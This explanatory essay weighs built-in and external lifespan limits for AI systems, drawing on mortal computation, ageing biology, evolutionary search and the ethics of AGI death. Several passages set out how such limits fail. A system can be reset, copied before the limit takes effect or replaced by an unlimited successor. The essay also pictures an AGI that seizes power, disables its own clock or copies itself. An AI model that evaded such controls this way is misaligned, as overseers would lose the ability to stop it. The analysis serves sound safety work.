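Hardware can limit a system's lifetime even if nobody designed it to. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described *mortal computation*, in which what a machine learns is useful only on the particular hardware that learned it. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes him as saying that such a computation "dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in Hinton's sense, because the same program or weights can run on another machine when the first one breaks.

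The idea depends on analog chips, which store a weight as a physical quantity instead of a number. A memristor, for example, is a component whose electrical conductance changes under a suitable pulse and then stays at the new value. The current through it equals the applied voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. An array of memristors therefore does a neural network's multiplication and addition physically. Manufacturing makes every component slightly different. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a network that learns on the chip can work around these differences, but that this fits it to that one chip.

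According to Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), mortal computation needs very little power and doesn't require precise manufacturing, but it gives up exact copies and backpropagation. Exact copies allow fast learning because thousands of identical digital agents can study different data and pool the results by averaging the changes to their weights. Backpropagation, the standard training method, works out how each weight contributed to an error and scales better than any method yet found for analog hardware. A young analog machine can still learn from an old one by imitating its outputs, but Hinton calls this slow and painful. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge. *Mortal Computation* (2023) is more favourable to mortality, arguing that a machine with general intelligence may need to be mortal.

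Analog hardware does not by itself make learning mortal. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural networks, describes chips whose weights are first trained on an ordinary digital processor. Engineers then set each chip's conductances to match those weights, and they can use the same file to set up another chip. Only training on the chip itself can tie the result to that device, and even then, whether it can be copied depends on what someone can measure. Kleiner notes that Hinton can be read in two ways. In the first reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know, so better measurement could in principle make it copyable. In the second, it uses properties of the hardware that no ordinary program captures.

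A recent experiment used a system that can be copied. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) trained arrays of up to 8,064 memristors to tell four species of bear apart. They used methods derived from Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm, which avoids backpropagation's backward pass. Each weight was the difference between the conductances of two memristors, and each update lowered one of the two conductances with a single weak pulse. Two versions of the method reached 89.5% and 89.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for backpropagation on the same devices. The updates used 460 times less energy than the usual procedure of repeatedly setting and checking each device, and the trained networks kept their accuracy for at least a month.

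In these two-layer runs, however, the experimenters measured the conductances and did the multiplications in software, so there was a digital record of what the chip had learned. The network that turned pictures into inputs for the chip was ordinary software throughout. The experiment shows that learning on such hardware is practical for a small task, but it does not show learning that nobody could copy.

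*The brain as a blueprint* (2025) lists variation between devices and the limited number of times they can switch reliably as practical obstacles to larger systems. Mortal hardware also would not let a designer control when a system dies, since one chip might fail within a week and another might last for decades.

### Twenty generations of copies

Digital systems don't have this protection, so a limit on them has to survive copying. With the counter that starts at 20, one system becomes two, then four, and after 20 generations there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, all of which stop. Reaching that number takes 1,048,575 copyings.

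Now suppose that each copying has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a copy without the limit, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − 0.000001) multiplied by itself 1,048,575 times, which is about 35%. The chance of at least one unlimited copy is therefore about 65%. The result depends strongly on the number of generations:

| Generations before all copies stop | Copyings | Chance of at least one unlimited copy |
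|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 65% |
| 22 | 4,194,303 | 98% |

Half of all copyings happen in the last generation, so a copy is most likely to lose its limit then. An earlier loss leads to more unlimited copies, because each descendant inherits it. A copy that loses its limit in the tenth generation has 1,024 unlimited descendants, counting itself, by the twentieth. The expected number of unlimited copies at the end is about 10.5, although some 73% of runs would end with three or fewer, because a few runs with early losses raise the average.

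Copies without the limit keep running after the limited ones stop. If one remains and has enough machines to run on, another 20 doublings will restore the population to a million, and this time none of its descendants will stop. A tumour begins in a similar way, with a cell that has lost the controls on its division.

The chance of loss per copying would have to be about one in a hundred million to bring the risk over 20 generations down to 1%. This may be achievable for accidental errors, because software can check each copy against the original and reject any that differ. Two separate limits that fail independently, each with a one-in-a-million chance of loss at every copying, would reduce the overall risk to about one in 50,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from lines of descent that lose one limit in one generation and the other in a later one. But a person who rewrites the surrounding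 software may remove both limits at once, and the odds of a copying error don't apply to deliberate removal. The example also assumes that a system can copy itself unaided for 20 generations, which researchers have to measure separately.

### Three ways a limit fails

A built-in limit can fail because somebody resets the clock or counter, even without tampering. Restoring a saved state from last month also restores last month's count, and operators routinely restore saved states for good reasons.

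A built-in limit can also fail if a copy was made before the limit took effect. The original then stops as designed, but the copy continues without the limit or with more time left. The patent's proposal for data with an expiry date has this weakness. A dataset stays available only while it receives regular stay-alive credentials, which its owner could withdraw from a user who failed to credit the data's creators. A user who had already saved an unprotected copy could keep using it.

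Finally, someone can build a successor without the limit. The old system may stop at its limit and leave no copies, while the new one carries on its work. Making the counter impossible to alter does not prevent this, because a limit inside one system does not constrain the design of the next.

An external limit is controlled by something outside the system that isn't copied with it. For example, the owner of a data centre can grant machine time for a month, or a service can issue access keys that expire every day. Restoring the system to an earlier state doesn't extend the grant. Each new copy needs its own grant, as does any successor that depends on the same machines or services. Unlike a counter inside the system, renewal also gives someone a regular occasion to ask whether the system should continue.

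Such a limit works only while its owner controls the system. Once the weights are on someone else's machines, the first owner can withhold further services but can't stop the system from running. Encryption helps protect a stored file, but Sterritt and Hinchey point out that an agent has to be decrypted to run, and the host can copy it then. A central permission service also brings back the false alarms of death by default, because one failure there can stop every system that depends on it. Its operator can reduce this risk by granting longer terms, but an unwanted system will then run for longer too.

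## What a population gains and loses when old members are removed

A built-in lifespan limit could be a bad idea even if it worked perfectly. The usual argument for a limit, which comes from biology, is that old members of a population take up places that newer and better ones could use, so a population whose members die on schedule should improve faster. The biologist August Weismann made a similar argument about animals in the nineteenth century. Most specialists now think he was wrong about animals, but some computer models support his argument, and engineers have improved a search for neural network designs by deleting the oldest designs.

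### Why animals age

Kowald and Kirkwood (2016), in *Can aging be programmed?*, raise two objections to Weismann. First, a gene for early death would help the species at its carrier's expense, and because selection between groups is normally much weaker than selection between individuals, carriers would lose out to neighbours without the gene. Second, Weismann's argument is circular, because old animals are worth replacing only if they have already worn out, which is what he had to explain.

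The standard explanation of ageing starts from Peter Medawar's observation that accidents, predators and disease kill animals whether or not they age. If these causes kill a fifth of a generation every year, 11% of it is alive after ten years and about 1% after twenty. A gene that causes a fatal illness at the age of twenty therefore harms only about one carrier in a hundred, and selection does little to remove it.

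Three theories build on this, and all could be true at once. In Medawar's *mutation accumulation* theory, harmful mutations that act late in life accumulate. Such a mutation, if dominant, settles at a frequency of about μ/s, where μ is the rate at which it arises and s is the disadvantage it causes. If it acts so late that s is 0.001 instead of 0.1, it becomes a hundred times as common. George Williams's theory of *antagonistic pleiotropy* concerns genes that help early in life and do harm later. High testosterone, for example, aids reproduction but may raise the risk of prostate cancer in old age. In Thomas Kirkwood's *disposable soma* theory, a body has to divide its energy between repairing itself and reproducing. In mathematical models of this choice, the best amount of repair is always less than the amount needed to prevent ageing.

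On these accounts, evolution produced ageing as a by-product, so ageing is not evidence that populations benefit from limited lifespans. But *Aging as a particular case of phenoptosis* (Skulachev, 2011) quotes Kirkwood and a co-author as accepting that selection might limit survival in exceptional circumstances. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) goes much further and calls programmed death (death caused by an inherited mechanism) an intrinsic feature of life. It argues that such mechanisms can become established when selection between populations or families is strong enough.

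Skulachev also holds that death frees space for offspring with useful new traits. Kowald and Kirkwood reply that most mutations are harmful, so the average newcomer is no improvement, and that an animal that has survived to old age is probably fitter than average. The supply of new variants also depends mainly on how early animals start to reproduce, and much less on when they die.

In a simulation that tested a related proposal, each animal inherited a maximum lifespan, with small random changes. Every 100 years, the simulation reversed which genes were good for fertility, so the population always had something to adapt to. The maximum lifespan rose whether it started at 20, 50 or 100 years, and no combination of settings tested made it fall.

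*The Penna Model of Biological Aging* describes a simpler model by Stauffer and Radomski in which the age of death rose without end when it could evolve freely. It settled at a finite value only when they tied the birth rate to lifespan so that a longer life brought no extra offspring. That assumption removes the main advantage an individual gets from living longer, and with it the main objection to Weismann.

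### A simulated world where early death wins

Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Programed Death is Favored by Natural Selection in Spatial Systems*, found a limit without that assumption. Their world is a grid of squares. Each square is empty, holds a resource such as grass, or holds a resource with a consumer living on it. At every step, four things can happen:

- A resource spreads into a neighbouring empty square, with probability *g*.
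- A consumer reproduces into a neighbouring square that holds only a resource, with probability *p*.
- A consumer uses up its square and dies, leaving it empty, with probability *v*.
- A consumer dies of built-in mortality, leaving the resource behind, with probability *q*.

Offspring inherit *p* and *q* with occasional small changes. The average built-in lifespan is 1/*q* steps, and a consumer with *q* = 0 has no built-in limit.

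If the population mixed freely, the type with the lowest (v + q)/p would win, so selection would push *q* to zero. But on the grid, a consumer's neighbours are mostly its relatives. Longer-lived consumers use up more squares, which leaves their descendants with fewer resources than those of shorter-lived consumers. Longer-lived mutants could do better for hundreds of generations before their lines fell behind.

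*Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* (2015), a longer paper by the same authors, reports that with *g* and *v* both at 0.05, *q* settled at about 0.18, a lifespan of between five and six steps. It also reports trials that introduced a single consumer into an established population. A newcomer whose descendants could evolve a lifespan limit took over an unlimited population in 2.5% of attempts, compared with 0.002% for one whose descendants could not. Unlimited newcomers never took over a limited population in several million attempts.

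The 2017 journal version of that paper gives two conditions necessary for a limited lifespan to evolve: consumers can't spread far, and resources are limited. When the resource could spread up to five squares at a time, the same values of *g* and *v* gave a *q* of zero. *q* also fell to zero when consumers reproduced sexually with partners from anywhere on the grid. Consumers that halved their consumption when resources ran low still evolved a limited lifespan, although this change might have made the limit unnecessary.

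Kowald and Kirkwood reproduced the main result but explained it differently. In their view, programmed death gives consumers a way to move. A consumer dies and leaves a resource, the resource spreads to the next square, and the dead consumer's relatives follow it. Five such events can shift a pair of consumers by one square. When Kowald and Kirkwood let consumers move directly, *q* fell from about 0.13 to 0.02 as movement increased. In runs where consumers moved 50 squares per step, the small remaining *q* shrank when mutations were rarer, which suggests that mutation kept producing early death even though dying early no longer brought any benefit.

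Werfel and colleagues had also tried limited kinds of movement, and in one version *q* fell from 0.18 to 0.03 without reaching zero. The two groups therefore agree that movement replaces most of the benefit of death. They disagree about the rest partly because individuals move different distances in their models. Moving 50 squares per step on a grid 250 squares wide largely mixes the population, and the original model predicts no benefit from death in a mixed population.

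Evidence from real animals mostly favours Kowald and Kirkwood. The spatial model predicts that animals in more danger from outside causes will evolve longer built-in lifespans. Guppies exposed to more predators do age more slowly, but studies of opossums, water fleas, fruit flies, and many birds and mammals suggest the opposite. Werfel and colleagues reply that the mainland opossums in one of these studies may simply have died young because predators ate them.

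The model's condition of limited spread will rarely hold inside a data centre. An owner can start a copy of an AI system on any suitable machine and reassign the machine afterwards, so copies don't usually run next to their relatives in places where resources are depleted.

### When the world changes faster than its members

Another group of models resembles software more closely. In Martins's model, each member inherits a fitness score with a small random change, and all scores then fall a little at every step because the environment is changing. Newborns compete for occupied squares, and a newborn with fitness f₁ beats an occupant with fitness f₂ with probability f₁/(f₁ + f₂). Members can't improve during their lives, so the population adapts only through births. When Kowald and Kirkwood re-ran this model, the maximum lifespan settled at about 5.5 steps, and a population with a lifespan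 limit of 5 wiped out one with a limit of 50.

The advantage depended on the changing environment. When they stopped the steady fall in fitness, the population with the limit of 50 won more than 95% of contests. They also altered a later model by Mitteldorf and Martins so that only one birth in a million changed fitness, and the short-lived type then won 4% of the time. Sexual reproduction removed the limit from both models, because offspring could inherit a long life from one parent and high fitness from the other.

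Libertini expressed the underlying trade-off as a formula. Suppose that a gene shortens life to a fraction *V* of its former length, and that this speeds the spread of another gene with an advantage *S*. The life-shortening gene becomes more common if

r · S · (1/V − 1) > S′

where *r* is the relatedness between its carriers and their neighbours and *S′* is the cost of dying early. Libertini used S = 0.1, V = 0.7 and S′ = 0.001, which means that the gene spreads if relatedness is above about 0.02. Kowald and Kirkwood object that he chose the cost independently of how much life the gene removes. With a cost of 0.02, which they consider more realistic, the gene died out in their calculation. By the formula, it would then need a relatedness of about 0.47, nearly that of full siblings.

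These objections weaken the case for programmed ageing in animals, but some of them apply less to AI. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1, so the left side of the formula is 0.043, which exceeds even the higher cost. Copying is asexual, frozen weights don't adapt to a changing world, and developers try to make each version better instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. One objection still applies, because developers can combine features from different systems and so can add an improvement from a line with a limited lifespan to one without a limit.

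### Deleting the oldest design

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used a fixed lifespan in a program that searches for good neural networks. The networks recognise what is in a picture. A design, or architecture, specifies the operations that a network performs and how they connect, but not its weights. The program therefore has to train a network before it can score the design. It works as follows:

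1. Create 100 random designs, train a network for each, and record its accuracy on pictures that it did not see in training.
2. Draw 25 times at random from the population, allowing repeats.
3. Take the most accurate design drawn as the parent.
4. Copy the parent, usually with one random change to an operation or a connection.
5. Train and score the child, and add it to the population.
6. Remove the oldest design and return to step 2.

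The program scores 20,000 designs and then picks the most accurate of them, even if that design was removed from the population long before.

The standard method differs only in step 6, where it removes the least accurate of the designs drawn. This can favor designs that were merely lucky, because training the same design twice gives different accuracies. Suppose these accuracies vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and 100 designs all have a true average of 90%. The luckiest will score about 92.5%. A better design with a true average of 91% would beat that score only about 7% of the time.

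A design with the top score appears among the 25 draws about 22% of the time. Under the standard method, it stays at the top until another design beats its score. If none does, it can have about 4,400 children over the whole search, and much of the search goes to variations of a mediocre design. Under the age rule, the same design has about 22 children and is removed after 100 rounds.

A design can outlast those 100 rounds only through its children. In 5% of cases, step 4 makes no change, so about one of the 22 children has the same design as its parent. The program trains this child from scratch, and a design that was merely lucky will probably score lower the second time. Good designs keep scoring well, so the program keeps copying them. Real and colleagues describe the rule as a form of regularisation, the general name for methods that stop a program from fitting noise.

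The age rule gave significantly higher average accuracy in four of five small-scale settings, which differed in their pictures and in the range of possible designs. The exception was a greyscale version of ImageNet, a large picture collection, on which the runs were extremely short. In the two settings with the widest choice of designs, every run with the age rule beat every run without it. Three full-size runs, one with the rule and two without, also favoured the rule.

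Real and colleagues also tested the explanation on a puzzle in which noise was the only difficulty. The program had to find a string made up entirely of zeros, and each string's score was its share of zeros plus a small random error. The two methods performed similarly on short strings, and the age rule did better on long ones. The researchers call this circumstantial evidence and leave a fuller test to later work.

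The search's best-known design, AmoebaNet-A, had an error rate of 3.34% on a standard set of small pictures, compared with 3.41% for a similarly sized network from an earlier search that used reinforcement learning (a method that rewards a program for good results). An enlarged version reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time, and another team soon reached 84.3% by enlarging the design further. These results show that the search found a good design, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the age rule. In the direct comparison, reinforcement learning eventually found designs about as accurate as those from the evolutionary search.

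### What is lost with an old member

Removing a design from this search loses almost nothing, because the program keeps a record of it. But an AI agent that has learned on the job may have skills that exist nowhere else, so removing it could lose them. Liu (2026) argues in *Time Without Death* that human societies are organised around this problem. People die and take their knowledge with them, and newcomers arrive ignorant, so each generation has to teach the next.

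Apart from some games about known endings and reversible promises, Liu's experiments ask what remains after members die. The main one used simple simulated learners, not language models. Each tried to match a hidden string of zeros and ones by making small changes, and random guessing would get half of it right. The population also had a shared record with limited space. Liu compared three conditions:

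- *Copying*: a dying member's skill passes directly to its replacement.
- *Loss*: the skill disappears, and the replacement has only what earlier members put in the shared record.
- *No succession*: each replacement starts from nothing.

The population's ability kept rising in both the copying and loss conditions but levelled off without succession. Individual members scored about 0.93 under copying and 0.92 under loss, so losing skills did not make them more capable. Liu then gave untrained newcomers only the shared record. They scored about 0.93 with the record from the loss condition but about 0.50, no better than chance, with the record from the copying condition.

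The gap is about 42 standard deviations, which is enormous for any experiment, but Liu acknowledges that it results from how the conditions were set up. Members in the copying condition passed on their skills without using the record, so they left nothing in it, and newcomers who received only that record could do no better than guess. The result shows that skills held only inside individuals can't reach someone who has access only to a record, but it does not show that copying prevents a population from keeping a record.

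In a further experiment, leaving a record was an inheritable trait that put members at a disadvantage, and selection determined whether it spread. Averaged over the different tasks, the trait spread no more when skills were lost than when they were copied. Loss weakly favoured record-leaving when the task was too hard to relearn in one lifetime, but this effect appeared at one level of difficulty and not at a neighbouring one. Newcomers could usually relearn the skill themselves, so the benefit to a member of leaving a record rarely made up for that disadvantage. A population whose members die with their skills may therefore not start keeping records unless somebody makes it do so.

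Liu also compared the simulated populations with three human genealogies. The Chinese data come from a database of about 659,000 biographies and measure status by offices held and examination degrees. The other two genealogies cover about 41,000 European nobles, ranked by their number of titles and positions, and about 257,000 mathematicians, ranked by the number of doctoral students they supervised. The table shows how closely the status of parents and children (or advisers and students) matched, and what share of the population belonged to the largest connected group.

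| Population | Correlation of status between generations | Share in largest connected group |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all skills copied | about 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Simulated, all skills lost but recorded | within the human range | 0.97 |
| Chinese elites, father to son | 0.55 (Tang dynasty) to 0.08 (Qing dynasty) | 0.07 |
| European nobles, father to child | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Mathematicians, adviser to student | 0.05 | 0.91 |

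Copying passes on status far more completely than any of the human groups does, which is unsurprising if a child receives its parent's exact skill. The figures for the three human groups also differ widely, although everyone in them was mortal. In China, the correlation fell as examinations replaced hereditary office. The way a society assigns positions therefore seems to matter a great deal, regardless of how much death contributes.

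The figures for connected groups are weaker evidence. Liu notes that records of academic advisers are much more complete than records of families, and missing records break a genealogy into pieces. In the simulation, Liu also counted all newcomers who learned from the shared record as one cultural lineage, which largely explains the 0.97. Liu considers the match with human data consistent with the theory but not proof of a cause. *Time Without Death* is also a preprint by a single author, so its results need independent checks.

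### Replacement without a fixed lifespan

Removing old members helps when places are scarce and the old ones keep theirs for reasons other than how well they perform now. They may have had a lucky score long ago, or earned their score before the environment changed. If neither applies, an age limit removes good members along with bad ones, and their replacements may be worse.

Turnover alone doesn't produce this benefit. Both methods in the image search removed one design for each one they added, yet the method that relied on old scores usually did worse. Replacing members on merit requires an up-to-date measure of merit. For example, the search program could retrain its five top-scoring designs every 100 rounds. This would add about 1,000 training runs to a search of 20,000, or 5%, and would reveal many designs that had scored well by luck. Real and colleagues compared the age rule only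 with removing the worst design, so it is unknown whether retesting would work as well as the age rule.

Another option is to keep old members but protect new ones until they have had time to develop. Real and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm by Hornby that does this by sorting a population into layers by the age of its genes, so that newcomers compete at first only with others of similar age. This requires choosing two more settings, the number of layers and the age gap between them.

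A fixed lifespan is simple. Nobody has to judge which members should stay, so a bad one can't remain for long because of a wrong or outdated measurement. This is attractive when testing is expensive or unreliable and replacements are cheap. It is much less suitable for an AI system that has taken months to train or an agent that knows its user well.

An owner can test whether an agent's knowledge would survive its deletion without deleting it. The owner can have the agent write down what it knows, then give the notes to a fresh instance and see how well it does the same work. This is Liu's test of untrained newcomers, except that the old agent is still there to fill any gaps. If a later version takes over, the owner can retire the old one instead of deleting it, which frees the machines just as well and lets the owner bring it back if the new one turns out to be worse.

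## Arguments for and against giving an AI a fixed lifespan

The arguments for a fixed lifespan concern human safety, fairness and the AI's own good. A fixed lifespan would also free up machines, but retirement does that just as well. The main argument against it is that ending the AI might amount to killing someone. *Synthesizing Methuselah* (Gibson, 2024) gives the fullest account of both sides.

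Gibson asks whether designers would wrong an artificial general intelligence (AGI) by adding code that permanently shuts it down after a set time or number of operations. The AGI he considers is hypothetical, with a mind comparable to a human one and the same moral worth as a person. It is a new mind, not a digital copy of a human brain. It does not age, but it can die.

### Whether a limit harms the AI

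One reply, which draws on Parfit's *non-identity problem*, is that a limit can't harm an AI that doesn't exist yet. Suppose parents implant an embryo that will become a deaf child instead of another that will become a hearing child. The deaf child is no worse off, because otherwise it would never have existed. Altering one embryo so that the child grows up deaf is different, because the same child would otherwise have been able to hear. Gibson thinks a lifespan limit is like the alteration, because designers could add a shutdown date without creating a different AGI, just as they could change the colour of its display.

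This is plausible for systems like today's, since a limit in the surrounding software leaves the weights unchanged. It is less plausible if the developer trains the model to take its limit into account, since that changes the weights and perhaps the character. Gibson allows for this case, in which the designers would be choosing between two possible AGIs, and suggests applying Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life.

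The case is harder if the developer would build the AGI only with a limited lifespan. The AGI would otherwise not exist, and a limited life may be much better than none. But a couple who would have a child only to sell it can't defend the sale by saying that the child would otherwise not exist. The developer's refusal to build an AGI without a limit is also a choice that needs to be justified.

Gibson argues mainly that postponing death is normally good. He compares limiting an AGI's lifespan to altering an embryo so the person lives 40 years instead of 80, and thinks the AGI's case is worse because it would otherwise have had no limit. That overstates the difference, because an ageless being can still be destroyed by accident. If the AGI faces a steady 1% risk of destruction per year, it will last 100 years on average. A 50-year limit reduces that average to about 39 years, which is a serious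 loss, but a 1,000-year limit reduces it by less than two days.

### Uncertain moral worth and spare copies

If an AI has no moral worth, a limit can't wrong it, and Gibson's argument does not apply. If nobody knows whether it has moral worth, one approach is to multiply the possible harm by the probability that it does. At a probability of 1%, ending one AI counts as a hundredth of a death, and ending a million counts as 10,000 deaths. Philosophers disagree about whether such small probabilities should carry this much weight. Uncertainty favours limits that stop a system but keep its file, because people can restart the system if they later conclude that it mattered.

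Uncertainty can also be a reason to install controls early. In CNN's 2017 report *Killing the immortal*, the ethicist Patrick Lin warned that if conscious AI with rights is possible, it may be too late to add a kill switch once such AI exists. His warning supports having a way to stop a system, but it doesn't support giving the system a fixed lifespan.

Whether ending one instance counts as a death when copies remain depends on what the individual is. If the individual is the weights, stopping an instance kills nobody. If it is a single conversation, a shutdown date for the whole version would cut few lives short. Gibson's argument best fits a single AGI that runs for a long time and builds up its own memories, but even then a copy reduces the loss. If psychological continuity is what matters, as Parfit thought, an AGI restored from last night's copy loses one day, while ending an AGI whose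 only copy is ten years old comes much closer to a death.

Liu proposes a stricter test, called *resettability*, under which an ending is like human death only if nobody outside the system can reverse it, switch it off or avoid it by copying the system. Almost no limit on a digital system would pass, because an operator controls the limit. The test is about whether death can shape a society of machines as it shapes human societies. It leaves aside what the machines experience, and a mind that an operator could restore but never does has still ended.

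### Whether an endless life would be worth living

A fixed lifespan might be a kindness if endless life would be unbearable. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that it would be, using a play about Elina Makropulos, whom a potion has kept at the age of 42 for three centuries. She has become so bored that she wants to die. As *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020) explains, Williams held that death is normally bad for the person who dies and that immortality would be intolerable.

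Both of Williams's claims rest on what he called *categorical desires*, which give someone a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a novel. A desire for lunch does not, because it matters only if one is going to be alive anyway. He argued that death is bad because it frustrates categorical desires, but that a person with a settled character would eventually run out of them. Her character might change enough to give her new ones, but Williams doubted that she could then look forward to that life as her own.

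Thomas Nagel replied that an immortal life could be an endless series of quests and discoveries, since people have adapted to many ways of living. John Martin Fischer distinguished pleasures that people want only once from those they happily repeat, such as good food and music. A more moderate view is that some people would become unbearably bored and others wouldn't, depending on their psychology.

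It is even harder to say how an AI would fare. Gibson notes that designers needn't give it a capacity for boredom, and that it could create virtual worlds to explore. But a perfect memory might make boredom worse. Christopher Belshaw points out that someone who has forgotten nineteen performances of *Hamlet* can enjoy the twentieth as if it were new. An AGI that forgets nothing would have to delete memories to get this effect, which might damage other parts of its mind.

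Another argument for a fixed lifespan is that people act because their time is short. Viktor Frankl thought that immortals could put everything off forever. Gibson replies that software has no tendency to procrastinate unless someone builds one in, and that many opportunities expire even for an immortal, such as the chance to spend time with mortal friends.

Even if Williams is right, tedium is a reason to let an AGI end its life when it chooses, but a poor reason for someone else to set the date before the AGI exists, because nobody can know that early whether it will be bored by then.

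### Upkeep, crowding and unequal lifespans

Gibson also considers the burden an ageless AGI would place on other people. If it has the same moral worth as a person, those around it have a duty to supply power, repairs and software updates, just as they have a duty not to let a person starve. That duty ends when a person dies, but it might never end for an AGI, so its makers would be tempted to design it to die.

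A duty to maintain an AGI forever need not be infinitely expensive, however. If upkeep costs $1,000 a year, a fund of about $33,000 earning 3% above inflation can cover it indefinitely. Covering only 50 years takes about $26,000, so a 50-year limit saves less than a quarter of the money. These figures assume the costs don't rise and someone manages the fund. An AGI that does paid work could also cover its own upkeep.

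If no AGI ever has to die, their numbers may outgrow the supply of electricity and materials. But a lifespan limit does little to prevent this unless copying is also limited. Without copying, the population would not grow even if no system ever died. If every system copies itself once a month and none die, the population doubles every month. If each system instead stops after twelve months, having made twelve copies, the population still grows by a factor of about 1.9998 per month.

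Limiting every AGI's lifespan treats them equally, but someone has to choose the limit. Gibson objects to choosing it for human convenience, such as having AGIs die when they become obsolete, because that treats them as tools. He also cautiously suggests that limiting every AGI's lifespan might amount to genocide under the 1948 Genocide Convention. That seems doubtful, since the convention requires an intent to destroy a group as such, and a company that keeps making new AGIs has no such intent.

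He thinks it would be worse to limit the lifespans of only some AGIs. Designers would have to choose which ones before any had done anything to deserve a longer or shorter life, so price would probably decide the matter, and those with short lives might come to resent the rest. This objection is strong if the AGIs are otherwise alike, but it only rules out unequal treatment, which designers could avoid by giving none of them a limit.

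### The ruler who never dies

Death has ended the rule of many tyrants whom nobody could remove, but an ageless AGI that took power might keep it for ever. It wouldn't need to be malicious. In Nick Bostrom's well-known example, an AI told to make paperclips does terrible harm simply by pursuing that goal. Gibson finds this a compelling argument for limiting every AGI's lifespan, as one more safeguard in case the others fail. He concedes that the AGI could remove the limit, copy itself or design successors without one.

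That concession weakens the argument considerably. An AGI that has defeated every other safeguard can probably disable a clock in its own software. The clock would be more useful against a system that can't alter itself but that people won't switch off, perhaps because they depend on it or because it serves those in charge.

However, a ruler can lose power without dying, as presidents do when their terms expire. An AI could likewise have access to money, machines and weapons only for a fixed term. This gives the main benefit of a fixed lifespan without a death, unless the AI can seize what it needs.

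Gibson concludes that prudence favours an AGI that ages, but that this does not justify the harm to it. He argues that the best reasons for a limit serve humans, whereas the question should be what serves the AGI. This argument is incomplete, because societies sometimes override an innocent person's interests to protect others, as in a quarantine. They usually require that the danger is serious, that the measure works and that nothing milder would do. The danger from AGI may well be serious, but a lifespan limit is likely to fail against the most capable systems, and giving them authority that expires is milder. Gibson's conclusion therefore seems right for an AGI with a person's moral worth, although the limit's weakness as a safeguard is a better reason for it than the one he gives.

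### Fixed and random endings

A lifespan limit can end an AI system on a known date or at a random time. In 2007, the philosopher Dennett suggested a random limit for humans in *Whole-Body Apoptosis and the Meanings of Lives*. Everyone would carry a mechanism that caused a quick, painless death at an unpredictable moment between the ages of 85 and 90. This would spare people a long decline, and neither they nor their families would have to decide when they should die. He made the time random because almost nobody would want to know the exact day.

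Dennett also suggested that people may have no right to use far more than their fair share of resources by living to 120. A referee replied that a healthy 120-year-old might contribute more than they consume, and that the limit would have to match the healthy lifespan, which nobody can predict 80 years ahead. Dennett's argument from decline is weaker for an AI, because its owner can often reverse the decline by restarting it or rebuilding its memory.

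Knowing its end date can also change how an agent treats others. Game theorists study this with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Let δ be the chance of another round, and suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) points on average. Defecting now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which is 5 points at once and then 1 per round. Cooperation is at least as good when

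3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5

A more forgiving strategy sustains cooperation only if the chance of another round, δ, is higher. If each player copies the other's last move, a player can defect once and accept one round of punishment, getting 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3. Cooperation then holds only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least two-thirds.

If two players know a game will last 100 rounds, neither has future rounds to lose in round 100, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People rarely follow this reasoning all the way back and often cooperate until near the end.

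A random ending avoids this only if it has no latest possible date. Under Dennett's scheme everyone is dead by 90, so strict reasoning would undo cooperation from that birthday backwards. A constant daily chance of ending sets no latest date, but it makes lifespans vary widely. A system with a 0.1% chance of ending each day lasts 1,000 days on average. About 10% of such systems end within 105 days, and 5% are still running after almost 3,000, with an average of another 1,000 days left. This kind of ending preserves the reason to cooperate, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about a ruler that never dies.

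Liu tested whether AI systems behave as the theory predicts. When a leading language model knew which round would be the last, it defected much more near the end, an effect of about 0.89, compared with about 0.16 for a simple learning program. When Liu removed the game's name and gave the moves neutral labels, the language model's effect fell to exactly 0. Liu concludes that the model had recognised a famous game rather than worked out a strategy. In games with no fixed end, the learning program's cooperation rate rose from about 0.04 to 0.32 when the chance of another round rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The language model cooperated almost always in both cases.

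These results come from one language model and only three repetitions, so they are weak evidence about AI systems in general. They suggest that a model's response to a deadline may depend more on how someone describes the situation than on the incentives. A developer who tested a model only on textbook games could overestimate or underestimate how strongly a deadline affects it.

Liu also ran a trust game between simple learning programs, in which investment was about 0.95 when commitments were final and about 0.05 when a player could undo them by returning to a saved state. In another experiment, programs watched others die and leave something for their survivors. They learned the pattern equally well whether or not they could be restored themselves, but the rate at which they made a sacrifice to provide for a successor was about 0.95 when they faced permanent loss and 0.05 when they could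 be copied. This contrast is unsurprising, since a program that loses nothing at death has little reason to prepare for it. None of the programs was a language model, but if the result carries over to more capable systems, a lifespan limit that an operator can reverse would do little to make an AI provide for its successors.

The game also assumes that each player cares only about its own score. An AI that cares about later versions or their reputation still has something to lose in its last round.

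### Whether a deadline shortens an AI's plans

A short life might leave an AI no time for dangerous long-term plans. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives an example in which no AI could take over for at least six months, so an AI that cares only about its reward within a shorter training episode has no incentive to support a takeover. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that runs indefinitely but plans only *N* steps ahead, so it never does anything for the sake of a benefit that would come later than that.

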